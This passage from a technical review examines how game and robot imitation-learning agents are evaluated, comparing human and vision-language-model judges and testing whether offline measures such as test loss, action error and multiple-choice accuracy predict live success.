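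In their written reasons, judges most often mentioned smooth movement, followed by how the player responded to its surroundings and whether it seemed to have a goal. Accurate and inaccurate judges mentioned smoothness about equally often, but accurate judges more often described the human-like player as smooth, while inaccurate judges more often took smoothness as a sign of a machine. Experience with games made no clear difference to accuracy.

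The judges also understood the question in different ways. They had to choose which video "navigates more like a human would in the real world". One objected that a jump in the video would badly hurt a real person. Another thought bumping into a wall looked human, because players do that when they get distracted. In a sample of 53 answers, 11 were clearly about how people play games and two about how people move in real life. The other 40 could have been about either.

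### Better, more human or preferred

In 2021, BASALT's organisers awarded a separate prize for the most human-like agent, using the same procedure with a different question. KAIROS won this prize and the main contest. The same agent can easily win both when most agents struggle, because an agent that wanders aimlessly is bad at the task and also doesn't look like a person.

Judgments of skill and human likeness can differ more when the agents are competent. The three navigation agents were about equally quick, but only one could pass for a person. Hitting a wall slows an agent down and would have counted as a fault in the Pixels2Play evaluation, but it convinced one navigation judge that a person was playing.

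Neither BASALT nor the navigation studies simply asked people which play they preferred. BASALT's "better overall" question came closest, but the instructions told judges to decide which player was more successful at the task. Asking for a preference would have let judges apply their own standards, such as how entertaining an agent is to watch.

The question developers should ask judges depends on what the agent is for. *Navigates Like Me* suggests that an agent for testing a game should look as if a player is controlling it, while a character in the game's world should move realistically. A player might run sideways to dodge shots, which would look odd in a villager.

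### Vision-language models as judges

Several teams now use vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to judge play. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a system for *Minecraft* whose 2025 version uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model writes criteria for each task, then scores video frames on six aspects of play, including task progress, use of materials and creativity. The researchers report 91.5% agreement with human ratings, at about an eighth of the cost. Scoring worked less well when the model didn't write criteria first.

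*PlaySuite* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026) uses a model, Qwen3.5-9B, to judge progress in 5,734 different games. The model lists visible events, such as a higher score or a new area, and a fixed rule converts the list into one of five levels, from no progress to completion. On 60 videos, the resulting level was within one level of a human rater's 90.4% of the time, while two human raters were within one level of each other 93.0% of the time.

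Agreement within one level is a lenient standard on a five-level scale. A judge that always answered "minimal progress", the second-lowest level, would meet it on every video that people placed in the bottom three levels. That might be most of the videos, because the agents made meaningful progress in only a minority of the games. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is a stricter measure. It was 0.624 among the six human raters and 0.605 with the model added. If alpha behaved like an average over pairs of raters, the model's agreement with people would be roughly 0.56. The model therefore seems slightly less reliable than another human rater.

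The PlaySuite judge receives one frame per second, which is enough to show a new level but not a shaking camera. People mentioned smoothness most when judging human-likeness, so a model that sees so few frames could measure progress well but judge style poorly.

Research on AI-built games shows more about how such judges fail, although it evaluates the games rather than an agent's play. In *SWE-Game* (2026), a model judging from video had a balanced accuracy of about 78%, compared with 93% for checks that ran the game's code. The video judge missed about a quarter of the defects, while the code checks missed 6%. In a small comparison, *GameCraft-Bench* (2026) found its model judge slightly more lenient than people overall. *GameAnything* (2026) got better results from a judge that combined replays with separate playtesting. The judge's scores on 40 games had a correlation of 0.87 with those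 of two people, and it ranked the six AI models that had built the games in the same order as those people did.

Judging pairs of videos introduces another error. When *MEDit-Bench* (2026) used a model to compare edited videos, the model tended to favour whichever came first. Its verdicts were the same in 83% to 87% of comparisons between repeated runs, so repetition alone wouldn't expose the bias, but showing each pair in both orders would.

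Recordings can also be harder for a model to judge than text. *BrowserArena* (2025) had GPT-4o compare web-browsing agents on 25 tasks. GPT-4o agreed with people 79% of the time when it received only a written log of the agents' actions, 68% with the log and screen recordings, and 48% with recordings alone. It was more confident when it had only the recordings. An imitation-trained game agent usually leaves no written explanation of its actions, so a judge has to rely mainly on the video. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may handle recordings much better.

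A model may misjudge single videos and still rank agents correctly, as with the Playroom team's automated evaluator. Ranking agents that play about equally well is harder. The BEDD videos and votes would help test this, because the 17 players range from random to expert. But for the closest pairs, researchers would need more human votes to tell whether the model or the people had the order wrong.

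## Offline scores that track results in Atari, NetHack and GameHorizon

In some studies, offline scores have followed live results closely. In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) trained imitators of many sizes on eight Atari games and on NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game that generates new levels for each run. In all nine games, the live score rose smoothly as test loss fell.

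### Loss and score in Atari and NetHack

The demonstrations came from programs rather than people. For each Atari game, the researchers trained an expert by reinforcement learning and recorded its play. For NetHack, they used AutoAscend, a bot that follows hand-written rules, and extended an existing collection of its games from 3 billion steps to 55 billion.

| | Each Atari game | NetHack |
|---|---|---|
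| Demonstrator | a trained neural network | a rule-based bot |
| Recorded steps | about 1 billion | about 55 billion |
| Imitators | up to 12 sizes, 1,000 to 5 million parameters | 10 sizes, 200,000 to 200 million parameters |
| Test recordings | about 100 runs | about 10,000 runs |
| Live runs per imitator | 100 | at least 500 |

Training budgets ranged from 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. At any one budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate model size, because a very small model can't learn enough and a very large one trains on too little data. Scores in live play also peaked at an intermediate size.

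Tuyls and colleagues took the lowest loss L at each budget C and fitted a power law:

L = a·C^γ + b

Here γ is negative and b is a floor that more computing does not remove. They then related the same models' average score R to their loss:

R = 1 / (a′·(1/L)^δ + b′)

They fitted the constants separately for each game. They say loss and score are highly correlated in every game, but they give fitted curves without a correlation coefficient.

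The curves also predicted the results of larger training runs, which is better evidence than fitting a curve to results that are already known. In NetHack, the loss of a new model matched the forecast almost exactly, and two models built for a high score did slightly better than forecast. The best agent scored 7,784 in the standard test with one character type, compared with 4,504 for the best earlier agent trained only on recordings.

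Still, the curve relating loss to score includes only one model per budget, and the budgets are far apart. It shows that a much lower loss brings a much higher score, but it doesn't show whether a 1% lower loss brings any improvement, which is what a developer needs to know when choosing between two saved models.

Even in this study, the best way to lower the loss differed slightly from the best way to raise the score. The table shows how ten times as much compute would be allocated under the fitted NetHack laws.

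| Aim | Increase in model size | Increase in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss | 4.1 times | 2.5 times |
| Highest score | 3.2 times | 3.1 times |

For 40 billion steps of data, the optimal model size is 138 million parameters under the loss law and 32 million under the score law. Training the larger model takes over four times as much compute. With that larger budget, the optimum under the score law is about 67 million parameters and twice as much data, so a developer who relied on loss would build a model about twice as large as the score law's optimum. But the uncertainty ranges of the two laws overlap, and a second fitting method gave nearly the same split of compute between model size and data for both loss and score, so the disagreement may not be real.

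### What helped them agree

Each curve covers a single game, so the loss could not fall because of progress in other games, as it may have for the pretrained Pixels2Play model. Pearce and colleagues later found similar power laws for imitation, but the coefficients depend heavily on the task, the network's architecture and how it encodes images, so the loss in one game does not predict the score in another.

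A single program also produced all the recordings for each game, so there were no weaker players to copy, and better imitation should bring the agent's score closer to the program's. In Atari, the scores levelled off when they reached the program's score. The relation between loss and score held even in NetHack, where the program, AutoAscend, averages about 17,000 points, far below the human average of about 127,000.

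Consistent demonstrators are probably easier to copy as well. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* compared two copies of one model, one trained on 8.7 hours of *Minecraft* play by people and the other on 8.7 hours of play by scripted programs. After five passes through the data, the copy trained on scripted play succeeded at 53% of tasks outside its training data, and the copy trained on human play succeeded at 35%. Increasing the human play to 40 hours raised its success rate only to 41%. The scripted recordings had other advantages, since they included only successful attempts and little wandering. The comparison also doesn't include test losses, so it can't show whether loss predicts success better when the demonstrator is a program.

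Tuyls and colleagues did not train on human games of NetHack because the available recordings lack the players' key presses. They also note that those players vary widely in skill. It is therefore unclear whether the smooth relation would hold for agents trained on human play, as most of the agents discussed so far were.

Training data was plentiful for Atari and NetHack. The best Atari models usually needed less than the billion steps available, and AutoAscend could always generate more NetHack games. The models therefore had less need for repeated passes over the same recordings than OpenAI's *Minecraft* models did, and less chance to memorise those recordings.

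The test recordings also came from the same game software as the live runs, with no video compression or change in brightness. In Atari, the imitator saw everything the demonstrator saw, but in NetHack it lacked some of the information AutoAscend used, because AutoAscend tracks events from thousands of steps earlier. Giving the imitator a longer history, up to about 4,000 steps, lowered its loss considerably. This missing history may be one reason the fitted scores level off well below AutoAscend's own.

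None of this removed distribution shift. The NetHack models received their previous action as an input, and the same kind of input encouraged copying in Pixels2Play. But NetHack is turn-based, so players don't hold down a key for 20 frames, and copying the last action is probably a much less effective shortcut.

Tuyls and colleagues measured play by game score, which changed often in the games they tested. The expert earned a reward every 3 steps on average in *Q\*bert* and every 76 in *Phoenix*, while AutoAscend earned one every 95 in NetHack. They left out *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are extremely rare, and don't claim that their results apply to such games. A NetHack score can also rise without the player getting closer to winning.

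Goals in a ball game are a rarer reward. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on the tabletop game Klask, trained versions of a small network on datasets ranging from 80,000 to 5 million steps of synthetic play. The version with the most data hit the ball more often and reacted faster, but its goal difference did not measurably improve. However, every version was within about 0.015 goals per episode of the demonstrator, so there may have been little room to improve.

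The choice of score can matter even when rewards are frequent enough to learn from. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that agents' average score per episode was hard to extrapolate, while a variant of the Elo rating used in chess extrapolated well. Those agents learned from rewards, not imitation, but an erratic score would also be hard to predict from an imitation-trained agent's loss.

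### GameHorizon's questions and live tasks

A newer benchmark found even closer agreement, with a different kind of offline score. For GameHorizon, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *GameHorizon Suite*, collected 5,000 hours of play by 100 experienced players in 21 games, including *Valorant*, *Minecraft* and *Cyberpunk 2077*. From these recordings they made 3,000 main questions with four options each, in three equal groups:

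- Which sequence of actions matches these frames and this short instruction?
- Which series of steps would achieve this goal?
- Which combination of strategy, goal, step and actions fits these frames?

The offline score is the percentage of correct answers. It differs from next-action loss because a model gets full credit for choosing the right option, however unsure it was. Most of the questions about actions also ask what the player is doing in the frames shown, which is closer to the job of an inverse dynamics model than to that of an agent. When the researchers asked four of the models about the player's next actions, average accuracy was 42%, compared with 60% for current actions and the 25% expected from guessing.

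Wang and colleagues tested 47 models offline and 12 of them live. The live test consisted of 20 long *Minecraft* tasks, divided into 62 subtasks such as collecting milk for a cake. After a failed subtask, the researchers reset the game to the state that success would have produced, so that one failure didn't affect later subtasks.

| Model | Offline accuracy | Subtasks completed live (of 62) | Long tasks completed live (of 20) |
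|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2% | 41 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75.3% | 35 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.5% | 29 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.7% | 23 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.8% | 21 | 2 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 65.6% | 18 | 2 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 63.2% | 17 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.3% | 12 | 1 |
| Step3-VL-10B | 60.6% | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 57.5% | 7 | 1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.8% | 2 | 0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 53.0% | 1 | 0 |

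The researchers report a clear positive association but do not give its size. In their published figures, the 12 models rank in the same order by offline accuracy as by number of subtasks completed, so the rank correlation is 1. The ordinary correlation, which also reflects the gaps between models, is 0.99. Accuracy on the action questions alone has a rank correlation of about 0.97 with live success.

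The perfect order is partly luck, because four pairs of models ranked next to each other differ by only one or two subtasks and could easily swap places if the live test were repeated. The researchers also picked three models from each of four levels of offline accuracy, which spread the models out and made them easier to rank. But a few swaps would barely reduce such a high correlation, so the association itself is hard to doubt.

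It is less clear why the offline scores track results. The models are mostly general-purpose, and the newer and larger ones tend to be better at nearly everything, so a test of chart reading might have ranked them in much the same order. Comparing the game questions with an unrelated exam would show how much the game content contributes to the match. In *Game2Player*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical of question-answering tests based on gameplay video, citing earlier work in which strong offline scores did not imply strong play.

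The result also doesn't cover dedicated game agents, because Wang and colleagues tested none of them live. They tested NitroGen, Pixels2Play and JARVIS-VLA, which was built for *Minecraft*, offline. These agents can't answer questions, so the researchers compared each agent's actions with the four options and counted the closest match as its answer. All three scored between 22% and 28%, about the same as guessing.

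That method may underrate them. On a separate set of *Minecraft* recordings, Pixels2Play scored only 26.8%, even though it had trained on *Minecraft*. An agent that chooses keys 20 times a second may play sensibly and still fail to match a written list of someone else's actions. JARVIS-VLA scored 54.2% on that set after training on the same kind of data, so a game agent can do well on the questions with such training.

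### Agents in games they have never seen

Pixels2Play and NitroGen have also done badly in live tests on unfamiliar games. In *OmniGameArena*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) built twelve new games so that no agent could have trained on them. Each game is scored from 0 to 1, for example by the fraction of an obstacle course completed or of the enemies' health removed. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* compares agents on five of these games, and its results for the first two agents below come from Lin and colleagues.

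| Agent | Training play | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels2Play | 8,300 hours by people | 0.037 |
| NitroGen | 40,000 hours by people | 0.064 |
| GameScaling, 0.8 billion parameters | 1,600 hours by people | 0.168 |
| GameScaling, 2 billion | 1,600 hours by people | 0.135 |
| GameScaling, 9 billion | 1,600 hours by people | 0.361 |
| Script2Play, 4 billion | 150 hours by scripted programs | 0.640 |

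On three of these games, random play averaged 0.032, Pixels2Play 0.029 and NitroGen 0.060, so Pixels2Play did no better than random play.

The three GameScaling agents did not improve steadily with size, but the dip at the middle size is probably noise. Each agent played each game only five times, and in the shooting game the 2-billion-parameter model's true average could be anywhere from 0 to 0.72. The largest model did better in three of the five games. But on the obstacle course, the average fell with each increase in size, from 0.18 to 0.10 to 0.08, though these averages are also very uncertain.

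Training on human play doesn't guarantee an advantage in new games either. When Jiang and colleagues tested the largest GameScaling model on two other sets of unfamiliar games, it made 9.6% and 23.6% of the possible progress. Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model of about the same size that wasn't trained on human play, made 14.3% and 30.0%. The two models used different software to play, which could account for some of the gap.

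The kind of play in the training data seems to matter a lot. Script2Play trained separate models on different mixtures of scripted play and tested them in Last Stand, a game in which players must avoid hazards without falling off a platform.

| Training play | Score in Last Stand |
|---|---|
| Dodging | 0.74 |
| Dodging and combat | 0.81 |
| Dodging and obstacle courses | 0.43 |

The model that also learned from obstacle courses kept moving forward and fell sooner. Adding combat data reduced the share of dodging data by just as much but did no harm, so dilution can't explain the earlier falls. This is fairly direct evidence that an agent can carry a movement habit from one kind of game into another, as Yue and colleagues suspected of their pretrained model. The comparison doesn't include test loss, however.

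A single offline score also can't predict results in every new game if the agents' ranking changes from game to game. Jiang and colleagues trained three versions of a 9-billion-parameter model, one on play by programs, one on play by a vision-language model, and one on both.

| Training play | Progress in PlayerBench's 50 games | Progress in GameWorld's 34 games |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 28.6% | 33.9% |
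| Vision-language model | 25.6% | 35.0% |
| Programs | 20.1% | 38.0% |

The versions rank in opposite orders on PlayerBench and GameWorld, so a single test loss that ranked them correctly for PlayerBench would rank them incorrectly for GameWorld. Some of the reversal could be chance, because the GameWorld differences are small and repeated tests of a model varied by up to about 2.5 points.

These results show that skill in familiar games often fails to transfer, but they don't show that test loss is a poor measure, because none of these comparisons in unfamiliar games reports the agents' losses. Pixels2Play might predict human actions in Lin and colleagues' games as badly as it plays them, in which case a test loss from those games would have indicated that it would play badly. It might also predict the actions well and still play badly. Researchers could find out by recording a few hours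 of human play in each new game and calculating every agent's loss on the recordings.

### When a lower offline score is informative

A lower test loss is a good reason to expect a higher score when the test recordings come from the same game and software the agent will play in, and the demonstrator plays consistently and at least as well as the developer wants the agent to play. The models should also use the same set of actions, since their losses aren't comparable otherwise, and should have trained on enough fresh data that memorisation isn't a concern. The game's score has to change often enough to reflect small improvements.

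A difference in loss also has to be large to predict which agent plays better. Tuyls and colleagues' models spanned a 50,000-fold range of compute, and GameHorizon's 12 models ranged from barely able to play to completing two-thirds of the subtasks, so the offline scores could separate weak agents from strong ones. Neither study gives much reason to skip the live test when comparing two versions of the same agent with nearly equal losses.

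Multiple-choice accuracy ranked general-purpose models well in one game, but nobody has yet shown that it can rank agents trained by imitation.

These studies all measured points, progress or completed tasks, and none measured whose play people preferred. The closest evidence that lower test loss goes with preferred play is still the rough agreement between test loss and blind fault counts across Pixels2Play's four model sizes.

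## Test loss and measured success in robot learning

Robot researchers often measure both test loss and live success for the same saved models, which game researchers rarely do. Like game researchers, they use behavioural cloning, training models on recordings of a person steering a robot arm through a task. Success is easy to measure because a task such as placing a nut on a rod has a clear outcome, and a simulated robot can attempt it a thousand times. The comparison with games is imperfect because robots make continuous movements instead of pressing keys, and most of these tasks take under a minute.

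### The saved model with the lowest loss

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gave an early warning about relying on test loss. The researchers trained networks on 200 demonstrations by one experienced operator of simulated robot arms. They tested each network at 40 points during training, using 50 rollouts each time, and compared the saved model that did best in the rollouts with the one with the lowest test loss. The figures are averages over three training runs.

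| Task | Success of the best saved model | Success of the saved model with the lowest test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Put a square nut on a rod | 80.7% | 2.7% |
| Use two arms to move a hammer from a closed container to a bin | 64.0% | 0.7% |

Test loss was lowest between epochs 100 and 300 of 2,000, but the success rate peaked much later. In many cases the loss and the success rate rose together. Using a larger test set didn't prevent this. In these runs, the researchers held back 30% of the demonstrations instead of their usual 10%.

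The 78-point gap is too large to be explained by picking the best of 40 noisy results, which overstates the best model's success rate by perhaps ten points. Across the tasks, choosing either the model with the lowest loss or the last one saved gave success rates 10% to 100% below the best.

### How loss can rise while actions improve

Overconfidence is a likely reason. These networks predicted each movement as a mixture of bell curves, whose widths represented the network's uncertainty. In rollouts, the researchers ignored the widths and had the robot move almost exactly to the centre of one of the curves. The widths therefore affected the loss but not the robot's behaviour.

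For a single bell curve in one dimension, the log loss on a frame is

loss = ln σ + e² / (2σ²) + 0.92

where σ is the width of the curve and e is the distance between its centre and the person's movement. Suppose a network predicts how far a gripper should move, in millimetres.

| Invented figures | Early model | Late model |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the person's movement, e | 5 mm | 3 mm |
| Width of the curve, σ | 5 mm | 1 mm |
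| Log loss | 3.03 | 5.42 |

The late model's movement is closer to the person's, but its loss is nearly 80% higher because its curve is far too narrow. Long training causes this overconfidence: the network learns to reproduce its training movements almost exactly, so narrow curves lower the training loss. On a new recording, the errors are larger but the curves are still narrow. With a width of 3 mm, the late model's loss would have been 2.52, lower than the early model's.

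The same can happen with discrete actions, as in the earlier example of an agent answering ten questions. A developer could check for overconfidence by rescaling each model's probabilities to fit some held-out recordings, then comparing the models' losses on other held-out recordings. If the later model now has the lower loss, overconfidence was hiding its improvement. Mandlekar and colleagues didn't run this check, so overconfidence is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of their result.

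### Test loss and action error in newer models

Many newer robot models learn to remove random noise added to recorded movements. The loss averages the network's errors over every level of noise. To act, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in several steps to produce a movement. Researchers can therefore also measure action error, the distance between the finished movement and the person's recorded one.

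Test loss can get worse while a robot's measured success improves. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* explains that a network trained for a long time on few demonstrations pulls any noisy input towards movements it has memorised. The right movement in a new recording isn't among them, so many of the network's individual corrections are confidently wrong and the loss rises. But the finished movement can still become better suited to the situation as training continues.

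*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared such measures with the success of real two-armed robots. The models in this comparison learned from an internal collection of 7,000 hours of recordings, rather than the 3,500 hours released publicly. The robots threw bottles into a bin, loaded plates into a dish rack and turned mugs upright, with 50 attempts at each task.

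Test loss did not correlate significantly with success. In one model, test loss fell at first and then rose while the robot kept getting better. Models with lower training loss succeeded more often, as did models with lower action error on held-out recordings. Action error had the strongest correlation with success.

If the recordings run at 30 frames a second, even the longest training runs went through the data only about two and a half times. Pearce and colleagues cited four passes as nearly harmless for language models, so heavy repetition seems an unlikely explanation. But neighbouring frames are so alike that one pass may have much the same effect as several.

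Allshire and colleagues found that using fewer repair steps lowered action error without making the robot more successful, probably because a half-repaired movement is close to an average of the plausible ones. Suppose people at a fork go left (−1) or right (+1) equally often. An agent that also picks a side at random has an average squared error of 2, while one that drives straight (0) into the wall between the two paths has an error of only 1.

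Success in simulation predicted success on the real robots well, with a correlation of 0.85 across 12 saved models. *Physical AI* cites an earlier study of six saved models in which simulation had an even larger advantage over action error. Success in a carefully matched simulator had an average correlation of 0.92 with real success, compared with only 0.31 for action error. However, that study measured action error on 25 training demonstrations, so it wasn't a proper held-out test. Game developers don't need to build a simulator, because they can test the agent in the game itself.

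### A chess king and a hundred demonstrations

Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, trained a simulated arm to move a chess king between two named squares. They fine-tuned copies of π0.5, a general robot model, each on 100 to 10,000 demonstrations from a scripted program that imitates human variability. Each copy then made 1,000 attempts, so the success rates are unusually precise.

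With 100 demonstrations, test loss was lowest after about 2,000 training updates, when the arm never succeeded. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled but the success rate had risen to 10%, so a developer who stopped at the lowest loss would have kept the worse model.

This is an extreme case, because a 10% success rate is still poor and the model had by then gone through its demonstrations about a hundred times. Kripner and Straka also measured loss and success on slightly different weights. They measured loss during training at a constant learning rate, and success after a short final phase in which the learning rate fell to zero.

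Action error fell steadily during training but was too coarse to show which models were better. After about 79,000 updates, it was between 22 and 24 mm for all five amounts of training data, while success ranged from 8% to 48%. A grasp that is off by only a few millimetres topples the king but barely changes the average error over the whole movement.

### The arm that never moved

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Simon Cowling compared four kinds of model on a real low-cost arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. The models came from an earlier study, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), and were trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations. Cowling scored 82 saved models on 25 further demonstrations that the earlier study had set aside for this purpose, then compared the scores with the results of 930 rollouts.

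Within each kind of model, lower action error was associated with more success, and the rank correlations between the two ranged from −0.23 to −0.88. But both improved with more demonstrations, and the correlations were no stronger than the number of demonstrations alone would produce. Among models of one kind trained on the same demonstrations, action error didn't predict which would do better.

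Across different kinds of model trained on 200 demonstrations, those with lower error tended to succeed less often, with a rank correlation of +0.90 between error and success. The model with the lowest error, a version of Diffusion Policy, succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. Part of this reversal comes from an unfair comparison, because Cowling scored that model on its next 24 steps and another on its next 100, and errors grow the further ahead a model predicts. Two other models did have the same 50-step window.

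| After 200 demonstrations | SmolVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Action error | 4.98 | 5.11 |
| Success in all rollouts | 38% | 73% |
| Success in rollouts where the arm started moving | 71% | 73% |

Nearly all of the difference in success came from attempts in which SmolVLA never left its starting position. The model that succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts failed to leave it in 96% of them. Four copies of SmolVLA, trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds, left the starting position in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten attempts, yet their action errors differed by about 1%.

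Test recordings can't contain this failure, because the demonstrator always moved eventually. Staying still can even count as the correct prediction, because each recording began with a short pause before the person's first movement. When Cowling cut the pauses from the training data, Diffusion Policy's success rose from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70, though its offline scores looked slightly worse.

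Dim light also contributed. The test room was darker than the room in the recordings, and in a test with brighter light the same Diffusion Policy models started in 16 of 50 rollouts instead of 2. This difference in lighting resembles the mismatch between recorded and live frames that hurt early versions of Pixels2Play.

Once SmolVLA's arm was moving, action error predicted success well, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Cowling proposes a separate offline test for failure to start moving, which would show each model the opening frames and check whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. A similar test might suit game agents. The smallest Pixels2Play model stopped moving in all five of Malyshau's *Quake* runs. A developer could save the frames from such stalls and check whether a new model would move when shown them.

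Diffusion Policy's test loss rose to between 2.8 and 5.3 times its first measured value, while its action error stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended every Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA run a tenth of the way through. However, Cowling ran only the final models on the arm, so this study doesn't show that success improved as the loss rose. That evidence comes from Mandlekar and colleagues, Kripner and Straka, and the early-stopping comparison in the Playhouse.

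Training loss was no better for comparing models trained on different amounts of data. Models trained on 12 demonstrations fitted them almost perfectly but succeeded least often. Training loss tracked success in the study by Allshire and colleagues, probably because their models had all learned from the same large dataset.

### Tiny weight changes and large changes in reward

Even two saved models one training update apart can behave very differently. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained networks to imitate a program that makes a simulated two-legged robot walk. They made the imitation as easy as they could. The program always did the same thing in the same situation, the networks could represent its behaviour, and they had 1,000 recorded runs of 1,000 steps each to learn from.

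Test loss fell smoothly during training, but the reward for walking swung widely, sometimes from one update to the next. The researchers then slightly changed the weights of a saved model that walked well, moving them in two directions. The loss changed smoothly and very little, while the reward jumped up and down.

The swings begin with noise in training. Each update uses a small random sample of the recordings, so the weights keep jittering around a good setting. The jitter changes each predicted movement slightly, which barely affects the loss. In a rollout, though, a slightly different movement changes the robot's posture, which changes its next movement, and the difference grows until the robot loses its balance. If a difference grows by 5% at each step, 0.001 mm becomes 17 mm after 200 steps.

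Block and colleagues illustrate this with a "cliff". In a version with one weight θ, whose ideal value is 0, and with invented numbers:

loss = θ²/2

reward = −θ² if θ is between −0.1 and 0.1, and −100 otherwise

Moving θ from 0.09 to 0.11 raises the loss by only 0.002, but the reward drops from about −0.01 to −100. If training keeps jumping between 0.11 and −0.11, every saved model has the low reward, but averaging their weights gives θ = 0, which avoids the drop.

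In practice, developers keep a running average of the weights:

new average = (1 − γ) × old average + γ × latest weights

where γ is a small number. In the walker experiments, running the averaged weights greatly reduced the swings and never hurt performance. Larger networks, common forms of regularisation and even unlimited fresh recordings didn't remove the swings. Larger batches and a falling learning rate did reduce them, but they made training slower.

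The chess robot's success rate also improved. With 10,000 demonstrations and 165,000 updates, it was 49% at a constant learning rate, 57% with averaged weights, and 60% when the learning rate was lowered at the end of training. In Cowling's tests, two Diffusion Policy models with averaged weights started moving in 12 of 20 rollouts, compared with 2 of 20 for two trained separately without averaging, but averaging made no difference to the other models he tested. Two models of each kind are too few to rule out ordinary variation between training runs.

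Most game characters can't lose their balance, so game agents are probably less sensitive to small differences than a walking robot, but pressing the jump key slightly late at a pit can still be fatal. Small differences can also grow when a model chooses among discrete actions. When Block and colleagues trained a network to write children's stories, versions a few updates apart sometimes continued the same opening quite differently. A comparison of two game agents could therefore depend partly on which update the developer happened to save. Testing several neighbouring saved models would show how much.

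### Scoring only the decisive moments

The Playhouse team argued that a few decisive actions get lost among thousands of idle steps. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents an offline measure designed to address the same problem. When a robot moves a bottle, the grasp has to be precise, but the path to the table can vary a lot. The path takes up most of the recording and produces most of the error, but it matters much less for success than the grasp.

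Their method works as follows:

1. A vision-language model looks through a held-out recording, first coarsely and then at intervals of 0.1 to 0.25 seconds around possible decisive moments.
2. It marks the shortest periods that decide success, such as the last 5 cm before a grasp, the last 10 cm before a precise placement, or the handling of something fragile. If the person tried the same step several times, it keeps only the last try.
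3. The researchers calculate squared action error within those periods only. They smooth the model's movements as the robot's software would and allow small differences in timing.
4. The score is the median error over all the marked frames.

Across 27 simulated robot models that differed in design, size, training time and amount of data, critical-interval error had a rank correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for ordinary action error, where −1 would be perfect. The model with the lowest ordinary error succeeded 10.8% of the time, while the one with the lowest critical-interval error succeeded 53.3% of the time, the highest rate of the 27.

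Ordinary error ranked models almost backwards when they differed only in how much data they had learned from.

| Share of training data | Success | Place by success | Place by ordinary error (lowest first) | Place by critical-interval error (lowest first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.8% | 5th | 1st | 5th |
| 40% | 17.9% | 3rd | 3rd | 2nd |
| 60% | 17.5% | 4th | 2nd | 3rd |
| 80% | 20.0% | 1st | 4th | 1st |
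| 100% | 18.8% | 2nd | 5th | 4th |

The rank correlation with success was +0.90 for ordinary error and −0.70 for critical-interval error. Most of the information comes from the model trained on the least data, which clearly had the lowest success rate but also had the lowest ordinary error. The other four success rates are too close together to rank reliably. When the models differed only in training time, both measures ranked all five correctly.

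Much of the improvement comes from choosing the right moments. Measuring ordinary error only during the marked periods, without the smoothing or timing adjustments, improved the correlation from −0.61 to −0.78. Shifting the periods by up to 40% of their length made little difference, so the marks needn't be exact.

Results on a real arm were less consistent. Each of the eight comparisons ranked only four models, so a perfect ranking had a 1 in 24 chance of happening by luck. When the same group had collected the training and test demonstrations, critical-interval error ranked the models perfectly in three of four comparisons. When different people had collected them, it did so in one of four, and in another it tended to favour the worse models. A model can get a high error just because it moves like the people in its training data rather than those in the test.

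### Decisive moments in a game

A developer would have to redefine the decisive moments before using this measure for games. Distance to an object can identify them when a robot grasps something, but success in a game also depends on aiming, jumping, pressing a button or choosing a corridor. The game could log shots, deaths and opened doors automatically, but the choices that led to them are harder to find, because a wrong turn may look uneventful and only matter a minute later. Huang and colleagues say their measure is less suitable for long tasks that depend on planning or memory, as most game levels do.

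Squared distance also makes little sense for key presses. The natural replacement is log loss over the marked frames, with credit for pressing the right key a few frames early or late. Mouse movement would have a separate error. Differences between players could cause more trouble than differences between robot operators, since two good players may handle the same fight in opposite ways.

Even then, the recordings would show only situations that people got into. This measure would miss an agent stuck facing a wall, just as it would miss the arm that never moved. Human corrections like those collected for Pixels2Play might help. A developer could keep some of them out of training and treat the first few seconds of each as decisive. The developer would also have to drop the rule of keeping only the last try, because an agent needs to recover from failed attempts.

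All of this would aim to predict success, not style. A robot can shove a bottle across the table before grasping it and still complete the task, and a game agent can jitter all the way to the exit. *R2S-Eval* (2026) addresses this for robots by having a vision-language model compare videos of their attempts, instead of relying only on success counts.

Critical-interval error could even predict human preference less well than ordinary test loss does. It discards the long stretches between decisive moments, where a robot's exact path hardly matters. In a game, those stretches are most of what a viewer sees, and they are where an agent bumps into walls, walks in circles or shakes the camera.
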